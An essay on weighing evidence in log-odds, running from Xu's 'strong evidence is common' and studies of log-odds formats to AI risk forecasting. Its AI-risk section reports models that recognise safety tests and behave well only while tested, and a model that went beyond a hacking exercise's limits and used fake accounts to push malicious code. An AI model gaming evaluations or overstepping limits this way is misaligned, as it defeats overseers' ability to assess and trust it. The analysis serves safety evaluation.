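In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu argues that everyday experience often shifts log-odds by a very large, though finite, amount. He puts the prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu at 1:1,000,000, or about −20 bits. After he introduced himself, people would probably have bet at 20:1 that his driving licence had that name on it, which is about +4 bits, so the introduction was worth about 24 bits. Xu makes much the same point about a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and a person who says "I can juggle". He suspects that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly end up with probabilities too close to 50%.

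In a Facebook discussion, Duncan Sabien called the 24 bits false and feared that so precise a figure would "cow less literate reasoners" into agreeing. Ronny Fernandez asked whether Sabien thought the prior should be higher or the posterior lower, since those two numbers determine the weight of the evidence.

Working out the likelihoods makes the figure easier to believe. If 5% of strangers give a false name, and false names are as varied as real ones, someone who is not Mark Xu will say "Mark Xu" about once in 20 million introductions. The real Mark Xu will nearly always say it, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 million to one, or 24 bits. Most of those bits come from the number of other names a liar could have given. A famous name is weaker evidence, because jokers and impostors choose it more often. One commenter said they would have been suspicious of a stranger who gave the name of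 Singapore's first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew.

Marcello Herreshoff shared Sabien's unease and gave a clearer reason for it. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no driving licence can raise the probability that its holder's name is real above 99.9%, or about 10 bits. Herreshoff argued that huge likelihood ratios usually make a wildly improbable hypothesis worth considering, and much less often make a plausible one nearly certain.

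A parody of Xu's post on LessWrong changed the question to "Are you evil?" An evil person would also answer no, so the answer is worth at most about 1 bit. The parody concludes, seriously, that strong evidence is common when a question has thousands of possible answers and the source is probably honest, but much rarer when the answer is yes or no and the source may be lying or mistaken. The distinction fits Xu's examples too. People use Bayes' rule mostly for disputed questions, rather than to learn a stranger's name, and disputed questions are often of the second kind.

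Xu says that a trader needs only 200:1 evidence to be 50% sure of being among the most successful 1% (99:1 is actually enough), and that such evidence might be easy to get. Satvik Beri, who works in data science and rarely uses Bayes' theorem, rejected a suggestion that a year of excellent returns would be enough. Markets stay in one pattern for long periods, so a strategy can succeed all year and be average the next. Beri also said that people become underconfident when they round strong evidence down to reasonable-looking odds, and overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them.

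Large weights also need care when they conflict. A LessWrong reviewer of Xu's post first took it as a reason to dismiss trillion-to-one evidence from anthropic arguments, which start from the fact that the observer exists, because everyday observation might be equally strong evidence in the other direction. The reviewer withdrew this three and a half years later. Weights of +40 bits and −40 bits add up to zero, but by Turing's theorem about misleading evidence, 40 bits in favour of a false hypothesis should turn up at most once in a trillion times. It is therefore far more likely that someone has misjudged at least one of the weights.

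A critic on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, faulted the way the community teaches the rule. Lessons stop after the mammogram problem, which supplies the prior and the likelihoods. Readers then guess both for questions such as whether aliens exist. As an example of where this fails, the critic asks how likely a coin of unknown bias is to land heads on the fourth flip after landing heads three times. To update on the first head, a reader would need to know how probable it was if the fourth flip will also be heads, and there is no obvious way to guess that. The solution is to spread the prior over every possible bias and update the probability of each. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the fourth flip has an 80% chance of heads.

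The three heads are then worth 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits. A reader who calculated the first weight correctly but used it for all three heads would get 3 bits, or 89%. The critic accepts that people who guess their numbers can forecast political events well if they regularly check their results, at least for near-term events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely.

### Does the scale suit the mind?

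Yudkowsky wrote in his essay on Bayes' theorem that people find Bayesian reasoning very difficult to learn and quickly forget it once tutoring ends. Log-odds might help if people already sense evidence on a logarithmic scale. Good and Jaynes both thought that one deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can notice, and Jaynes invited readers to confirm this by introspection. If they were right, a change from 50% to 56% should feel about as large as a change from 99% to 99.2%, since each is about one deciban.

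Jaynes and the Arbital guide both appeal to the Weber–Fechner law, by which equal ratios of physical intensity feel like equal steps. For example, doubling the intensity of a sound seems to add about the same loudness whether the sound was quiet or loud. But the law describes the senses, and beliefs might not follow it. Yudkowsky adds the condition that people must be able to make their feelings of belief and evidence proportional to the logarithms.

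*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports an experiment in which fifteen University of Michigan students watched an experimenter draw poker chips from a bag. 70% of the chips were one colour and 30% another, and after each draw the students judged which colour was in the majority. Five students gave probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, five stated odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. By the third draw, the students with the logarithmic scale were 60% more accurate than those who gave probabilities, and the students who stated odds were 43% more accurate. By the twentieth draw, these advantages had shrunk to 24% and 22%. Most of the benefit thus came from using odds rather than from the logarithmic scale.

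All three groups were too cautious. Each chip was worth 1.2 bits, but the students who used the logarithmic scale moved by only about a third of that on average, and those who gave probabilities moved by less than a quarter. Even so, most students' log-odds rose roughly in a straight line with the evidence, which gives the logarithmic scale some support as a description of how belief changes.

Odds also confused people. In a second session with 60–40 bags, seven of the ten students who used odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips drawn so far, and Edwards left those results out of the analysis. The percentages are rough because each group had only five students, but *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) also found that estimates came closest to Bayes' rule when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale.

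A more direct test comes from Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*. Thirty undergraduates solved 18 medical problems in each of three formats, without pencil and paper. Half of them read only an explanation of each scale. The other half also learned the calculation and saw a worked example. In a second experiment, 36 students received no explanation of the calculation but practised on 180 problems in a single format, and saw the correct answer after each one. The shares of exactly correct answers were:

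| Preparation | Probabilities | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale explained | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Scale and calculation explained | 3% | 53% | 85% |
| Scale explained, then practice | 4% | 35% | 73% |

Odds and log-odds make the fairest comparison because both formats give the student two numbers to combine, while the probability format gives three. Juslin and colleagues think that people naturally adjust an estimate by a fixed amount for each new piece of information, which works only when the numbers should be added, not multiplied. Yet log-odds had almost no advantage over odds in exact answers until students had learned how to combine the numbers. Before that, most students seem to have averaged the prior and the evidence instead of adding them.

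The log-odds problems were also very easy. In one, the prior was −2 and the weight of a positive test was 0.48, both in powers of ten, so the answer was their sum, −1.52. A student could get this right without knowing that it means a probability of about 3%. Juslin and colleagues call the improvement "nominal" for this reason. Students could have improved without understanding the scale or being able to use it on a new kind of problem.

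Edwards had proposed military information systems in which people would judge how probable each report was under each hypothesis and a machine would combine their judgements. The Swedish students could do the machine's part in their heads when the problem supplied the weights, but readers of Yudkowsky's essays usually have to find the weights themselves. None of these experiments taught people to use log-odds as a habit and then tested whether their everyday judgements improved.

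## Weighing evidence about AI risk

People who weigh evidence about AI risk have to supply the likelihoods themselves. For example, developers test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intend, by putting it in situations where it could misbehave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time. A misaligned model passes 95% of the time, because it usually recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 99:95 in favour of alignment, or 0.06 bits. A failure has a ratio of 1:5, or −2.3 bits, so one failure cancels 39 passes.

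Suppose 99% of aligned models and 95% of misaligned ones pass a given test. One pass is then 0.06 bits of evidence that a model is aligned. A hundred passes add up to 6 bits if the results are independent given whether the model is aligned, enough to raise someone's confidence in its alignment from 50% to 98%. But a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. In the extreme case, each model either passes every test or fails every test, so the 99 passes after the first add no evidence.

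A perfect test record can be evidence that a model is misaligned. If aligned models fail only by accident, with an independent 1% chance on each test, about 37% of them pass a hundred in a row. If 95% of misaligned models pass all hundred because they recognise every test, a perfect record is 1.4 bits of evidence for misalignment.

Tests that models don't recognise as tests are much more informative. If a misaligned model passed such a test only half the time, each pass would provide almost 1 bit of evidence, about 17 times as much as before.

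Models do often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this influenced a choice it made. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. In cheema's view, Anthropic says too little about how much, and in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody can estimate how often a misaligned model would pass, a probability the example set at 95%.

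Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it. Both explanations predict good behaviour during a test, so observing it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

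Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because the company's alignment assessment did not find any. It also argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. The first argument depends on the second. If the assessment never raises a false alarm and would catch a severely misaligned model 90% of the time, finding nothing provides 3.3 bits of evidence against such misalignment, but only 0.15 bits if it would catch one 10% of the time. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes.

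METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had warned in March that this awareness might weaken the assessment of another model, Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the new report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would have given much the same result at a higher risk, the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR's agreement then rests on the models' limited capabilities, and that evidence will weaken as models become more capable.

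### What another person's forecast is worth

Many people summarise their view of AI risk as a P(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, began with claims that would each make doom less likely, such as that the most powerful AI will not try to seize control (50%) or that researchers can find a way to align superintelligent AI (20%). Combining them gave 30.63%. Robins then applied three "Bayes factors" for other evidence:

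| Evidence | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom have failed | 0.75 | −0.42 |
| Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, think doom very unlikely | 0.2 | −2.32 |
| AI developers and officials seem unworried | 0.6 | −0.74 |
| Total | 0.09 | −3.47 |

He multiplied 30.63% by the three factors and got 2.76%, but Bayes factors multiply odds, not probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is −1.18 bits, and the three factors together are −3.47 bits. The sum is −4.65 bits, which is a probability of 3.8%. The mistake is more obvious with a factor above 1, such as 5. Multiplying 30.63% by 5 gives 153%, which can't be a probability, whereas multiplying the odds by 5 gives a probability of 69%.

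The choice of factors matters more than this slip. One commenter suspected that Robins would have picked different factors if his initial analysis had produced a different number. A factor of 0.2 means superforecasters would be five times as likely to make such low forecasts if AI is safe as if it will cause a catastrophe. Robins justified this factor by saying that when he and the superforecasters disagree, he is probably the one who is wrong. That is a reason to defer to them, but it does not establish a ratio of five to one.

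His figure for the superforecasters, an average of 0.12%, came from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had deliberately looked for forecasters sceptical about AI risk. This selection made low forecasts nearly certain whether or not AI is dangerous, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The superforecasters presumably also knew that past predictions of doom had failed and that AI companies were pressing ahead, so the three factors partly count the same evidence twice.

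In 2026 Robins decided that his use of Bayes factors had been wrong. He dropped the one for failed predictions, partly because nobody would be alive to record a successful one. He also dropped the one for developers and officials, who might have missed the danger or gone ahead despite it. His own analysis now gave 42.22%. (He put the equivalent figure for 2025 at 37.5%, and the final result at 3.38%.) The median superforecaster in a newer survey gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

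0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Applying the same weights to log-odds gives a much lower answer. The two forecasts are −6.82 and −0.45 bits, and

0.6 × (−6.82) + 0.4 × (−0.45) = −4.27 bits,

or 4.9%. The methods differ most when one forecast is extreme. If the superforecasters had said 0.0088%, a hundred times less, the average of probabilities would have fallen only to 16.9%, while the average of log-odds would have fallen to 0.3%.

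Averaging probabilities makes sense if the weights are probabilities too, meaning a 60% chance that the superforecasters have the right view of AI and a 40% chance that Robins does. The weights then have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose both sides agree that some event is worth 2 bits in favour of doom. Updating the average of 17.42% gives 46%, while updating each forecast separately and averaging with the old weights gives only 32%. The correct answer is 46%, because the event was more likely under Robins's view, so the weight on the superforecasters should fall from 60% to about 40%. An average of log-odds doesn't need new weights, because it rises by exactly 2 bits whether people update before or after averaging.

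In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) distinguishes forecasts based on separate evidence from those based on the same evidence. If two experts give probabilities of 15% and 20% based on separate evidence, multiplying their odds gives a combined probability of 4.2%. In bits, their log-odds sum to −2.5 − 2.0 = −4.5. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for two plain probabilities means averaging the log-odds. With equal weights, this gives 17%.

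The figure of 4.2% assumes that both experts started at 50%. Each forecast reflects a prior as well as evidence, and combining the forecasts should count the shared prior once and add each expert's evidence to it. If both experts had started at 1%, or −6.6 bits, one would have needed +4.1 bits of evidence to reach 15% and the other +4.6 bits to reach 20%. The same two forecasts would then combine to −6.6 + 4.1 + 4.6 = +2.1 bits, or 81%.

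A forecast has no fixed likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule, because the ratio depends on where the forecaster started, how well they judged their evidence, and how much of it the listener already had. Suppose the superforecasters who arrived at 0.88% judged their evidence perfectly, and Robins had none of it. If they started at 50%, their forecast provides −6.8 bits of evidence and should move Robins from 42% to 0.6%. If they started at 1%, it provides −0.2 bits and should move him only to 39%.

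### Changes of mind that people can predict

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried about AI whenever a better model came out. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But Carlsmith argued that people who already expect to be more worried later should become more worried now.

His example was GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose someone thought there was an 80% chance that it would be frighteningly capable, and expected to put the probability of doom at 50% in that case and at 10% otherwise. Their probability before seeing it should have been

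0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

This person could predict the direction of the change, because a rise was 80% likely. The likely small rise to 50% balances the unlikely large fall to 10%.

Because the average of your possible future probabilities has to equal your current one, a probability can grow x-fold at most 1/x of the time. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 10%. Robins put it at 2.76% in 2025, so he should have seen at most a 16% chance of ever reaching 17.42%. He reached it within about a year, but he attributes most of the rise to his change of method, and the limit applies only to changes that come from evidence.

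Carlsmith once made a mistake of the kind he describes. He put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5% and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid an existential catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that.

The argument works only if the future reaction will be a reasonable response to evidence. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is afraid of flying and knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane. This person should not raise their estimate in advance.

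The balance also holds only for probabilities. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis 10% and is about to run a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result adds 2 bits and takes them to 31%. A negative result subtracts 2 bits and takes them to 2.7%. The chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%, so the average probability afterwards is

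0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 10%,

the same as before. But the average change in log-odds is

0.26 × 2 − 0.74 × 2 = −0.96 bits.

Because the hypothesis is probably false and evidence favours the truth on average, its log-odds will probably fall. Someone who subtracted the 0.96 bits in advance would lower their probability to 5.4% without having learned anything. Anyone following Carlsmith's advice therefore has to average the probabilities before converting to bits.

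### Whether today's evidence can settle anything

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that ordinary events may provide almost no evidence about whether AI will end in catastrophe. Astronomers agree about how orbits work, so new observations bring their estimates of an asteroid impact together, whatever they believed at first. People who disagree about AI risk disagree about the mechanism itself. In one account, AI systems deceive their developers until it is too late, and in another, institutions keep AI under control. Both accounts predict a world like today's, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, and another year without catastrophe barely changes the odds.

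According to the essay, the priors may also depend on the language in which people state their theories. One formal approach favors simpler hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. But a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. If the difference is large and the evidence is only a few bits, the choice of language largely determines the answer.

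New events may even move people's estimates further apart. In the essay's example, an AI model finds many unknown security flaws. One side concludes that AI is getting out of control, and the other that the shock will lead to regulation. Suppose the first side thought such a discovery had a 40% chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance if not, and the second side thought the reverse. If both started with a 50% chance of catastrophe, both gave the discovery a 30% chance, so the discovery does not show which side understands AI better. But the first side's estimate of catastrophe rises to 67%, and the second's falls to 33%.

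The essay recommends that the two sides agree in advance on an early sign of catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One possible sign is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own.

A commenter replied that the world already contains plenty of relevant evidence. Arguments about doom rest on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and people can check these models against everyday facts, which often provide strong evidence, as Xu argued. The commenter imagined a planet that no meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants could still work out from physics what a moon-sized meteor would do. The essay's author answered that everyone there accepts the physics, and that even a large amount of data is useless if the rival accounts predict it equally well.

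That answer is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the accounts predicted the data equally well. In his 2025 post, Robins mentions two papers, from Anthropic and OpenAI, about misaligned behaviour in existing models. They lowered his probability that AI would be aligned by default from about 60% to 40%, a change of −1.2 bits. For the papers to have a likelihood ratio of 1, people who expected alignment by default must have thought such results just as likely as people who did not. Both sides can easily claim this afterwards by adjusting their accounts to fit what happened. Agreeing on signs in advance prevents this, so the essay's recommendation is good even if its main argument goes too far.

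A shift of 1.2 bits is still small compared with the disagreement about AI risk. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a concerned group gave it 25%, a gap of 8.4 bits.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks that part of such disagreements may come from asking only for a probability, which mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose three faces of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are unknown. Someone might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have one. But only one face in six definitely has a star, and four in six could have one. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, which measures the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, which is the share that the evidence against it doesn't rule out. The gap between them measures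 ignorance. Lohn argues that ignorance matters far more than randomness in AI risk, because there is little data and no history of similar catastrophes.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean that a quarter of the evidence points towards it and three-quarters against, with nothing left unknown, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The expert might instead have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. The log-odds are −1.6 bits in both cases, because they measure the balance of the evidence but not the amount, which Keynes called its weight.

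Lohn's distinction can change the result when experts combine their views. The earlier figure of 4.2% came from counting the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against catastrophe. If those percentages instead represent ignorance, the experts have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

The brief describes several weaknesses of this approach. Different rules for combining contradictory expert opinions can give different answers. If the experts who said 15% and 20% express no ignorance, one rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%, while another puts Belief at 3% and Plausibility at 32%. Forecasters also have more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility. Finally, a government cannot work out how much to spend on a precaution from a range of 0.1% to 99.7%.

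Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The sceptical and concerned groups might see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against one.
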